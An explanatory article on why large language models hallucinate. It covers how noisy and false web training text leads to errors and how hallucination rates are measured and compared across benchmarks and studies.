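# Hallucination in Large Language Models: Noisy Web Training Text and the Cost of Occasional Errors

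## How a language model gets its facts, and how its errors are counted

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large amount of existing text, most of it from the web. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look up facts like a date, a drug dose or who holds some office. The answers are fluent and often right, but some are false, and the false ones tend to sound as confident as the true ones. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations.

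Web text contains many mistakes, and a language model copies some of them. It would make other mistakes even if every sentence in its training text were true, because of how it is trained.

### Learning from the next word

Take the sentence "Angela Merkel was born in Hamburg". It is true, but Merkel grew up in Templin, in East Germany, so a careless writer could easily put Templin instead. Training on the sentence goes roughly like this:

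1. Software splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The model receives the opening, "Angela Merkel was born in", and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Early in training these numbers are close to noise. Later on, names of towns get most of the probability. Say Hamburg has 20%.
3. The training software compares this with the word that really follows and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word. For Hamburg at 20% the penalty is 1.61. At 60% it would be 0.51.
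4. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, very slightly in the direction that makes the penalty smaller.

This happens for every token in the training corpus, the text from which the model learns. No person or program checks where Merkel was born. If the next page has "Templin" in that place, the software penalises the model for giving Templin too little probability and raises that probability. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says that no statement in the corpus is labelled true or false, and that the model gets only examples of fluent language to imitate.

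Suppose that nine in ten pages continue this opening with Hamburg and one in ten with Templin. The average penalty is lowest, at about 0.33, when the model gives Hamburg 90% and Templin 10%. A model that gave Hamburg 99% and Templin 1% would be closer to the truth, but its average penalty would be higher, at about 0.47. Training therefore pushes the model to match how often people write each continuation. It favours the true one only in so far as people write it more often than any particular false one.

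Training produces parameters that make some continuations of a text more probable than others, not a database with an entry for Merkel that lists her birthplace and a source. To write an answer, software runs the model on the text so far, uses the probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the software always picks the most probable token, the sentence about Merkel's birthplace ends in Hamburg. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, one sentence in ten ends in Templin, and both versions read equally well.

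### From base model to assistant

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's post, divides training into two stages. The first, next-word training on the corpus, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given "Where was Angela Merkel born?" it may produce the answer or another quiz question, because quiz questions often follow one another on the web.

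Developers turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which trains it further on example answers, people's ratings of its replies and tasks that software can grade. Most of the model's facts come from the corpus. Post-training has more influence on whether the model answers at all, how much detail it gives, and whether it ever produces the words "I don't know".

A deployed assistant may answer from memory, using only its parameters and the question, or it may first search the web and answer with the retrieved pages included in the text it continues. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, treat these as separate modes of deployment, and it matters a good deal which one a published figure describes. OpenAI noted in 2025 that ChatGPT has browsing on by default, while many developers who build on the same models leave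 it off. Search supplies facts that the parameters lack, but what the model has reliably learned still matters. As Yona and colleagues point out, a model with no usable signal of its own uncertainty has no basis for deciding when to search or how to weigh a retrieved page against the answer it would otherwise have given.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model, whatever its cause. This definition is close to OpenAI's, but the field has no agreed definition. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (2025) traces the term to 2017 work on programs that turn data into text. It proposes a definition that also includes incoherent statements and statements that a human expert judges to be unverified.

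Some of the disagreement is about what to compare the model's statement with. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates factuality errors, which conflict with the real world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with a document the user supplied. For example, a summary is unfaithful if it says the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine when the supplied article says the regulator approved it. Noise in the training corpus matters mainly for factuality.

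Kalai and colleagues mention another common definition, in which a hallucination is output with no grounding in the training data. The choice of definition hardly matters for a corpus without errors, since a false statement could not have come from it, but it matters a lot for the real web. A model that repeats "Templin" from a mistaken page has produced something false but fully grounded. Under the grounding definition, this is not a hallucination, so the count would exclude the errors that noisy text causes most directly.

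Yona and colleagues would instead limit "hallucination" to confident errors. They treat a wrong answer with an appropriate hedge ("possibly Templin, but I am not sure") as a hypothesis for the user to consider. This view has some merit, because a hedge gives the reader a reason to check. Many tests still count the hedged answer as wrong. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, mark an answer that contradicts the reference as incorrect "even if the contradiction is hedged".

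### Four causes

False training text is the simplest cause to picture: people wrote "Templin", and the model learned to write it too.

Training text that was correct when written can cause errors once it is outdated. A 2020 page that names Merkel as German chancellor became outdated when she left office in December 2021. A model has little or no text from after its knowledge cutoff, and older pages in the corpus may outnumber newer ones. Many tests cannot detect this kind of error. Wei and colleagues, for example, deliberately excluded questions whose answers change over time.

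A model can also get a fact wrong because the fact appears too rarely in its training text. The corpus may contain a village councillor's birthplace once, or never. The model has still learned from millions of other sentences that "was born in" is followed by the name of a town, so it gives some town the highest probability. If that town is wrong, the model has produced a falsehood that wasn't in its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that base models will make errors of this kind even when the corpus contains no mistakes.

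Models also make errors by guessing when they are unsure. When the training text on a subject is thin or contradictory, a model could reply that it does not know. Whether it does so depends largely on post-training and on the tests that developers want their models to pass. Most of those tests do not deduct points for wrong answers, so a model can score higher by guessing than by admitting that it does not know.

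*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), a survey that sorts causes by whether they arise in the data, in training or when the model is running, concludes that a hallucination rarely has a single cause. The village councillor's invented birthplace, for example, required both the gap in the corpus and the model's tendency to guess. The causes are still worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. Teaching a model to abstain can help where its probabilities are spread over many towns. It helps much less where a thousand pages agree on the wrong town, because the model's probabilities then show no uncertainty that could prompt it to abstain. Yona and colleagues call such confident errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only better knowledge will remove them.

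### Counting the errors

Error rates for long answers are based on claims, which are single checkable statements such as a date of birth. The claim error rate is the share of all claims that are false, and the answer error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one false claim. Suppose a model writes ten biographies with ten claims each, and five of the hundred claims are false. The claim error rate is 5%. The answer error rate is 10% if all five false claims are in one biography, and 50% if they are in five different ones.

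Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) use short questions with a single answer, so each answer makes one claim. SimpleQA, a well-known benchmark by Wei and colleagues, has 4,326 such questions. A grading program compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last category covers abstentions, which are replies that give no specific answer, such as "I don't know".

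When a model can abstain, its "hallucination rate" depends on which questions are counted. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 15 incorrectly, and abstains on 25. Its errors make up 15% of all questions, 20% of the 75 it attempted, and 37.5% of the 40 it did not answer correctly. All three percentages are correct, and each could reasonably be called a hallucination rate.

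The choice can reverse a ranking. In the table, model A is the one just described, and models B and C are equally invented.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 95 | 10 |
| Wrong | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Abstained | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 20% | 5% | 60% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 37.5% | 100% | 16.7% |

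Model B has by far the best record but scores worst on the last measure because it never abstains, while Model C scores best despite getting most of its attempted answers wrong. The last measure is still useful to developers, because it shows how a model behaves when it lacks the right answer. But someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs to know the share of attempted questions that the model gets wrong.

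Published figures use all of these denominators. OpenAI's blog post divides by all questions and equates the resulting error rate with the "rate of hallucination". Wei and colleagues report the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly, and the 20% figure is 100% minus that percentage. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, divide the number of incorrect answers by the total number of incorrect answers, partially correct answers and abstentions. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, uses the same formula.

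The error rate also depends on which answers the grader counts as partially correct. Jackson and colleagues put "25" in that category when the reference answer is 24.8. If the grader moved five of model A's 15 wrong answers there, the model's error rate would fall from 37.5% to 25%, though its answers were the same. Jackson and colleagues also tell each model beforehand to answer only if it is confident, which presumably affects how often it abstains.

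A single document can use "hallucination rate" for several measures. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, the term first means the percentage of factual claims with an error in real ChatGPT conversations. The same passage also gives the share of responses with at least one major error, and an accompanying chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, plots both on one axis labeled "Hallucination Rate". A few paragraphs later, the term means the share of all SimpleQA questions that the model answers wrongly. The blog post shows that the denominator is all questions, because it also gives the abstention rate for two of the models, and the shares of correct answers, errors and abstentions sum to 100%. The system card's wording, accuracy "for attempted answers", suggests instead a figure like 15/75, which leaves out abstentions.

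Other documents don't state the denominator, so their percentages could be any of the three rates. In a later document on GPT-5 and sensitive conversations, OpenAI explained the rate only as "checking how often the model hallucinated". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the same phrase from the company's account of PersonQA, its test of questions about people.

Some benchmarks avoid the choice by combining right and wrong answers in one score. Jackson and colleagues subtract the percentage wrong from the percentage right, which gives model A 45 on a scale from −100 to 100. Wei and colleagues suggest letting the user set the penalty for an error. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses nine, model A scores −75, because a model must be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero.

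Grading errors also affect all of these figures, whether a person or a model does the grading. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of their questions and estimated from the disagreements that around 3% of the benchmark is faulty. Reputable websites sometimes contradicted each other, for instance on when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Long answers are harder to grade. When OpenAI had people recheck claims from ChatGPT conversations that its grading model had assessed, they agreed with the model on 75% of them, so small differences between models on such a measure do not mean much.

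### Confidence and calibration

An error does less harm if it comes with a warning, so researchers also measure calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 75% confidence, 75% of them are correct. Wei and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. They asked the model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. They also asked it the same question 100 times and counted how often the most common answer appeared, assuming that the model is more confident in answers it repeats more often.

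A model can be well calibrated without showing which of its answers are wrong. Yona and colleagues distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Model A got 60 of its 75 attempted answers right, or 80%. If it attached "80% sure" to all 75, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the reader could not tell which 15 were false.

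## How much of the training text is wrong

In the invented example of Merkel's birthplace, one page in ten named the wrong town. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for real training text as a whole, but researchers have counted false or contradictory statements on particular topics and in particular sources. The shares they found range from a few percent to more than half.

### From the web to a corpus

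Most training corpora begin with a crawl, in which software visits web pages, follows their links and saves copies. The best-known public collection comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that has scanned the web regularly since 2008 and lets anyone download the results. Its scans since 2019 have saved an average of 2.74 billion pages each (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*). Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025, *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*). Sites that require a subscription or login are probably underrepresented, according to Pew Research Center, so the crawl misses some professionally edited text.

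Developers then convert the saved pages to plain text with software that strips out menus and code. This often leaves very little. Only 58% of the saved pages that Visokay and colleagues counted had at least 500 characters of main text. Filters remove pages in unwanted languages, pages of repeated words or symbols, and pages with profanity or hate speech. Other software deletes extra copies of the same text, because a press release may appear at hundreds of addresses. Finally, developers decide how much of each source to include. Meta gave extra weight to Wikipedia and other highly factual sources when it built the corpus for its Llama 2 model, according to *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey of research on hallucination by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025).

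None of these steps compares a statement with the facts. OpenAI filtered GPT-3's web text by its similarity to collections of high-quality writing, and the developers of another model, Falcon, used hand-written rules. Zhang and colleagues conclude that simple rules of this kind still dominate, since a corpus of trillions of tokens is far too large for people to check. The false sentence "Angela Merkel was born in Templin" differs by only one word from the true sentence "Angela Merkel was born in Hamburg" and has the same grammar, so a filter that scores style will keep both or drop both. A filter for profanity and hate speech would not remove either sentence.

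Filtering out badly written pages may still remove some errors, if those pages also contain more mistakes. Removing duplicates helps when many sites have copied a falsehood word for word, but it also deletes copies of true statements and usually leaves reworded versions of both.

### Twelve disputed medical claims

The most direct count of false claims in training text comes from *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025). The researchers searched three public corpora, Dolma, C4 and RedPajama, for 12 disputed or debunked medical claims, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. Studies like this have to use public corpora because most companies do not publish theirs.

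For each claim, the researchers searched for documents that contained both of its keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism". Because the two words often appeared on the same page by chance, they took up to 100 documents in which the words were within 200 characters of each other. They then had OpenAI's model GPT-4o label each document as supporting the claim, opposing it or unclear. The share in the table is the number of supporting documents divided by the number that took either side. The researchers also extrapolated from the sample to estimate the number of supporting documents in the whole corpus.

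| Claim | Dolma: share supporting | Dolma: estimated supporting documents | C4: share supporting | RedPajama: share supporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy works for arthritis | 66% | 330 | 95% | 54% |
| Fluoride in water causes cancer | 61% | 5,000 | 75% | 56% |
| Gerson therapy (a diet regime) treats cancer | 52% | 7,200 | 50% | 57% |
| Antiperspirant causes breast cancer | 43% | 1,800 | 54% | 47% |
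| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 | 44% | 25% |
| Ivermectin treats COVID | 30% | 27,000 | none | 35% |
| Masks reduce oxygen levels | 29% | 390 | 0% | 33% |
| Chelation treats autism | 23% | 990 | 44% | 24% |
| Chelation treats cancer | 20% | 780 | 19% | 0% |
| 5G causes COVID | 13% | 7,000 | none | 4% |
| MMS (a bleach solution) treats autism | 6% | 120 | 58% | 5% |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 | 4% | 10% |

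C4 predates the pandemic, so it has no entries for COVID.

The claimed link between vaccines and autism had by far the most supporting documents, but more documents rejected it. If the 46,000 supporting documents are 31% of those that took a side, about 100,000 rejected the link. Far fewer documents discuss magnet therapy for arthritis, and two thirds of those in Dolma that took a side supported it. This may be because people are less likely to debunk a claim that doesn't alarm them.

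These percentages are rough. With a sample of 100 documents, a figure like 31% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and the real uncertainty is larger because the share excludes the many unclear documents. Some of the C4 figures are based on very little text. The 58% for MMS, for example, corresponds to an estimated eight supporting documents.

Jia and colleagues picked these claims because they are disputed, so the shares are not an error rate for medical text, let alone for the web. They also looked at one true statement, that the MMR vaccine is safe and effective at preventing measles. Of the Dolma documents that took a side, 17% opposed it, largely based on personal anecdotes.

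The researchers then put the claims to four general-purpose models. Three were trained on corpora in the study: OLMo Instruct on Dolma, Flan T5 on C4 and Alpaca on RedPajama. The fourth, LLaMA 3.1 Instruct, was trained on an undisclosed corpus. All four are small models from 2024 or earlier, much weaker than current chatbots. When asked directly ("Is there any evidence that X causes Y?"), they denied the claim in 85% of answers and supported it in 10%. When asked a question worded as if the claim were true ("How does X cause Y?"), they denied it in only 54% and supported it in 31%. Each form of the question received only 48 answers, one from each model for each of the 12 claims, so the number supporting the claim rose from about five to 15.

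When asked directly whether chelation therapy, a treatment for metal poisoning, can treat cancer, for example, all four models correctly answered that no reliable evidence supports this use. When asked how it treats cancer, Flan T5 simply answered that doctors use it for that purpose, while the answers from Alpaca and LLaMA 3.1 suggested that it might work before mentioning the lack of evidence. One likely reason is that models continue text in the way it begins, and the first question resembles the opening of a debunking article while the second resembles the opening of a page promoting the treatment. Models with extra medical training did little better. Their answers supported 17% of the claims when the question was direct and 27% when the question assumed the claim was true.

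The models did not clearly repeat a claim more often when more of their training text supported it. None of the three models with known corpora denied the fluoride claim or the magnet claim, which had the highest shares of supporting documents in Dolma and C4. Across all the claims, however, the correlation between the share of supporting documents and the models' tendency to endorse the claim was only 0.28, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With 12 claims, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance. The correlation with the number of supporting documents was slightly negative, at −0.20. The study shows that the false claims were in the corpora and that the models sometimes repeated them. To show that one caused the other, researchers have to add false text to a corpus and see what changes.

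Most of the supporting documents in Dolma came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. Very few came from research papers, medical encyclopedias or forums for clinicians. Jia and colleagues suggest that developers could use this finding to filter medical text by source. But filtering out blogs and patient forums would also remove much of Dolma's text explaining some everyday medical abbreviations. Patient forums, for example, accounted for 61% of the documents that used "Abx" for antibiotics.

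### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Wikipedia is one of the sources that developers trust most, and it contains errors too. For *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues drew 700 single facts at random from the English edition of November 2024. A program built on a language model searched the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed that 23 of them were contradicted elsewhere. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence. Semnani and colleagues call the figure a lower bound because the program may have missed some contradictions.

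The 3.3% figure is a lower bound on contradictions, not on errors, so Wikipedia's true error rate could be lower or higher. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave the age of another architect, Lúcio Costa, as 29 in 1936, but Costa's own article gives his birth date as February 1902, which would make him 34. At least one of the two statements must be wrong, but both would count as contradicted if they were sampled. A false statement about something that no other article mentions would not count.

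The same study gives much higher figures by topic, including 17.7% for history, but these are not comparable with the 3.3%. They refer to claims that the program flagged as potentially inconsistent, before people checked them, and in the random sample people confirmed only about half of the flags.

Many of the contradictions are small. Semnani and colleagues sorted 331 of them, from articles that Wikipedia's editors treat as especially important, and found that 55% concerned numbers. In 23%, the figures differed by one unit, often a year. A reader might not care about a one-year difference, but it makes an answer wrong on a benchmark that asks for the year.

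Benchmarks that take their answers from Wikipedia have the same problem. In AmbigQA, a set of questions meant to have unique answers, 4.0% of the answers conflicted with other text in Wikipedia. In FEVEROUS, a test of fact-checking software, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported did. Some answers counted as model errors may therefore be errors in the answer key, as Wei and colleagues also found with SimpleQA.

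### Pages written by machines

Language models write or edit a growing part of the web. Visokay and colleagues ran detection software on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text written or edited by a model. The share was close to zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

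The share of this text was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites but about 6% on .edu and .gov sites, which belong mostly to American universities and government bodies. Small businesses, local groups and other sites that few pages link to had more of this text than prominent sites.

Other estimates are much lower. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) draws on 490,000 English-language pages and gives 9.4% for .com sites and 0.8% for .gov sites in early 2026. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* gives Pew's overall figure for July 2026 as about 10%. Both teams took pages from Common Crawl and used the same detector, Open Pangram, so the difference must come mainly from how they handled the pages and the scores. Pew reported the share of pages that the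 detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text, added a second detector for English, and adjusted for both missed pages and false alarms. The threefold gap between two careful studies is a good reason to treat both numbers with caution.

New pages contain far more machine-written text than old ones. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) classified about 35% of websites newly published by mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew also found 35% for pages dated after ChatGPT's launch, although only 10% to 15% of its pages had a date.

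Dolezal and colleagues tested whether factual accuracy falls as the amount of AI text rises, and found no statistically significant evidence that it does. There may still be an effect too small for their test to detect, and particular errors could still spread. Suppose a model invents a birthplace for the village councillor, someone puts the answer on a website, and a crawler saves the page. The mistake may then end up in the next model's training text, where it looks like any other statement about the councillor. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that errors can become entrenched in this way.

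### Text planted in bulk

Some publishers deliberately produce falsehoods in large quantities. Altemir Marinas and colleagues describe the Pravda network, a Moscow-based disinformation operation that published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and flooded search results and web crawlers with pro-Kremlin material. They take the case from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard also keeps a list of "unreliable AI-generated news" websites, which had 1,254 entries in the version cited by *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of sites that consist mostly of machine-written text.

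Even if a crawler saved all 3.6 million articles that NewsGuard counted, they would make up only about 0.2% of the usable pages in an average Common Crawl scan. The danger is greater on narrow subjects. A few hundred planted pages about an invented scandal involving a minor official might be almost everything the web has on it, at least until journalists investigate, whereas tens of thousands about vaccines would compete with a large body of accurate text. However, NewsGuard counted published articles, and it is unknown how many of them end up in a training corpus after filtering and deduplication.

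### No overall error rate

No one appears to have measured the share of factual statements in a web corpus that are false. Mohsin and colleagues write that common web scrapes contain "2-3% demonstrably false factual claims" and attribute this to studies, but they cite only the survey by Zhang and colleagues for it. That survey's discussion of training data gives no percentage and says only that web corpora often contain "a significant amount of fabricated, outdated, or biased information". The 2–3% figure should not be used without a measurement to support it.

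A model can hallucinate less often than the share of false examples in its training data, although Mohsin and colleagues treat that share as a minimum. In the Merkel example, 10% of the pages were wrong, yet a model that always picks the most probable town would answer correctly every time.

Some related percentages do not measure how much of the training text is wrong. Altemir Marinas and colleagues cite a finding that 2–6% of pages in Common Crawl contain hate speech, which is a separate problem from factual error. The 3.3% figure for Wikipedia measures contradictions in a single, heavily edited source. Dolezal and colleagues did examine factual accuracy, but their main result concerns whether accuracy changes with the amount of AI text, and they sampled new websites rather than a filtered corpus.

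Deciding what is true is a bigger obstacle to measuring errors in training text than the size of the corpus. Semnani and colleagues needed only 700 facts to estimate, within two percentage points, how often Wikipedia contradicts itself. Because they compared Wikipedia with itself, they didn't have to decide which claims were true. Someone checking random web pages would need a reliable source on everything from local history to drug doses, and would also have to decide how to treat fiction, opinions, and statements that were true when written.

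Even an accurate average would be a poor guide to any particular answer. In Dolma alone, the share of documents supporting a disputed medical claim ranged from 4% for microchips in vaccines to 66% for magnet therapy.

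## How a false statement in training becomes a model's answer

In the study of 12 disputed medical claims, the amount of text supporting a claim poorly predicted whether the models repeated it. Whether false pages agree with one another matters a great deal, and a count of those pages does not measure this. The kind of text in which a falsehood appears may also matter.

### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

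*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known test of copied errors, has 817 questions about things that many people get wrong, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracies. One question asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis, which is a common belief, but in fact nothing in particular happens.

Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because people often write it. They contrast it with GPT-3's answer to 1241 × 123, which was 14,812 (the product is 152,643). GPT-3 made this mistake because it had not learned to multiply, not because it was copying, since hardly anyone has written that wrong answer on the web. A model that predicts its training text better should make fewer multiplication mistakes, but it may repeat popular misconceptions more often.

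The first results matched this prediction. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, gave true answers to 20.4% of the questions, while the smallest, with 350 million, gave true answers to 37.0%. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest model said you would have seven years of bad luck, and the smallest said "You smash a mirror". A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of a sample of the questions.

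Part of the decline comes from the scoring. A reply such as "No comment" counts as true because it asserts nothing false, and the smallest model gave many uninformative replies. Only 14.2% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 18.2% for the largest model. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, which leaves less room for vague replies.

Lin and colleagues also discarded draft questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, which biased the test against that model. Still, larger GPT-3 models scored worse on the 380 questions that had not gone through this filter, as did larger models in a separate family, GPT-Neo/J. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so odd phrasing probably did not cause most of the errors.

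The finding that larger models do worse on TruthfulQA no longer holds. When Lin and colleagues added newer models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI to their paper, scores were already rising with size among the larger models. In January 2025 the benchmark's creators wrote in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that the most capable models now often scored highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance. Much of the gain comes from post-training, which can remove common misconceptions, but they added that scores seem to rise with size even in recent base models.

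Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, looked for where the trend reverses, using the scores of 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, TruthfulQA scores first fell as models grew and then rose. The turn came at about 0.12 billion parameters in OPT and about 7 billion in Falcon. Two families with carefully selected training text, Phi and Qwen3, showed no decline at any size tested. This suggests that better text can prevent the decline, although Amin notes that other parts of the training also changed between Qwen generations.

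The turning points are rough estimates because some families contain only three or four models. For Pythia, the family with the best data, the estimate is 3.5 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion.

High scores on TruthfulQA also call for some caution. *HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark, reports that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or outdated. In the original multiple-choice version, several wrong options often paraphrased one another, so a model could do well by picking the odd one out. TruthfulQA's creators replaced it with a two-choice version, but *Judging by the Cover* describes a simple statistical program that can tell true answers from false ones in this version without seeing the question, using only surface features such as length, hedging and the number of negations.

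### Five misprints, or one mistake copied five times

TruthfulQA tests models on falsehoods that many people repeat. These are coherent errors, meaning that they take much the same form, or follow the same rule, wherever they occur. Misprints, by contrast, are usually scattered, because different writers make different mistakes.

Suppose ten web pages list a village councillor's year of birth. Five give the correct year, 1961, and the other five contain misprints: 1916, 1951, 1960, 1962 and 1967. A model that copies these frequencies gives 1961 a probability of 50% and each wrong year 10%. If the model always answers with the most probable year, it is right every time, although half of the pages are wrong.

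If the five wrong pages had instead all copied 1916 from one another, the model would give 50% each to 1961 and 1916, and could answer with either. If one of the correct pages were then removed, 1916 would lead by 56% to 44% and the model would give the wrong year every time. With five different misprints, the model would still answer 1961 after losing that page, because 1961 would have 44% and each wrong year only 11%.

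The same number of pages is wrong in both cases. The misprints give different years, so the correct year appears more often than any one of them, and the model can answer correctly without being able to recognise the truth. This only works when the software picks the most probable answer. If it samples answers according to their probability, then with five correct pages out of ten, half of the answers are wrong in either case.

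### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

Training might also favour the truth for reasons other than this splitting of the vote. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematics. The main corpus contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in the same format, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

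One of the problems is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which gives 2x + 15. In the scattered version of the corpus, a program put a random error into each wrong solution, so this one might end in 2x + 11. In the coherent version, wrong solutions to the same type of problem all used the same false rule. For brackets, the rule was to multiply only the first term, so 3(2x + 5) became 6x + 5 and the answer became 2x + 5.

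Krestnikov then measured how much probability each model gave to the correct solution compared with all the wrong ones:

share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + the sum of P(wrong) over every possible wrong solution]

The sum covers every wrong solution the error program could have produced for that problem, an average of 12 in the scattered version. Half of the solutions in the corpus are correct, so a model that only copies frequencies scores 50%. The table gives this share and two pairwise measures, which compare the correct solution only with the one wrong solution that was in the corpus.

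| Model size (parameters) | Scattered errors: share against all possible errors | Scattered errors: share against the one error in the corpus | Scattered errors: pairs in which the correct solution scored higher | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
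| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When the errors were scattered, the largest of these models gave the correct solution a share of 59.0%, nine points more than if it had copied the frequencies in its training text. When the errors followed one false rule, no model favoured the correct solution. The shares in the last column are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were 46.7% to 49.3%.

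Small models give some probability to solutions they have never seen, so the low shares for small models with scattered errors do not mean that these models favoured falsehoods. Krestnikov trained some models on a related set of arithmetic problems with no wrong solutions, and the smallest still gave only 64.1% to the correct ones, while the 86-million-parameter model gave them 99.7%. On a second corpus, in which each problem appeared with either a correct solution or a wrong one, the 86-million-parameter model gave correct solutions a 59.4% share, and their advantage was already visible at 12 million parameters.

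### Why the pairwise test overstates the effect

Most earlier research on contradictory training text compared the correct answer with one wrong answer. Suppose a model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong, in any of 12 equally common ways. It gives 50% probability to the correct solution and about 4% to each wrong one. The correct solution always scores higher than any single wrong one, with 92% of their combined probability (50 out of 54), even though the wrong solutions together also get 50%.

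In the experiment, the pairwise measures also overstated the advantage, by three to four times for the largest model. The real advantage was nine points, but the pairwise share was 27.6 points above chance and the percentage of pairs won was 37.4 points above chance.

Krestnikov demonstrated the problem by adding a second false rule to the smallest model's corpus and choosing randomly between the two false rules for each training problem. The correct solution then won 79% of pairs, up from 47%, but its share against all wrong solutions stayed at about 48%. An earlier version of the paper presented the increase to 79% as evidence that models filter out complicated falsehoods, but Krestnikov has withdrawn that claim.

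Someone who sees only the model's answer does benefit, though, when training errors are spread across different wrong answers. Krestnikov tested the 86-million-parameter models on 500 problems, always picking the most probable next token. The model trained with scattered errors solved 52.8%, compared with 35.5% for the model trained with one false rule.

Models favored a false rule more often when more of the solutions followed it. When 60% of the solutions followed the rule, the smallest model scored the false solution higher in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. Random errors had much less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model still gave correct solutions a 36.1% share, compared with the 20% they would have had if it had copied the frequencies.

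### Wrong answers with a hidden pattern

False statements can differ from one another and still follow a pattern. In a further experiment, Krestnikov made wrong answers by adding one of ten fixed amounts to the correct result. In one corpus, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the amount, so a model could learn to predict the error. In another, a program picked each amount at random.

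Across models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share of the probability was between 54.5% and 56.8% with random errors, and between 43.1% and 44.7% with the learnable pattern. The share was just below 50% when the pattern was harder to learn because it depended on two or three digits. Predictable errors therefore lowered the correct solution's probability more than random errors did.

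The models still gave the correct answer more probability than the false one. In the 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the pattern selected. The low share may also mean that these models were less confident in the arithmetic, since the two corpora did not contain exactly the same problems.

Not every consistent rule escaped correction. When a rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, the correct solution got 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

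### From mathematics to web facts

The nine-point advantage probably does not carry over to facts like birth years. In mathematics, one method produces the correct answers to thousands of problems, so each correct solution helps the model solve others. The model has no such method for working out the councillor's year of birth and has to memorise it, just as it would memorise a misprint. Some web facts do support one another, as when one page gives a birth year and another gives the person's age at an election, but these links are much looser than the rules of algebra.

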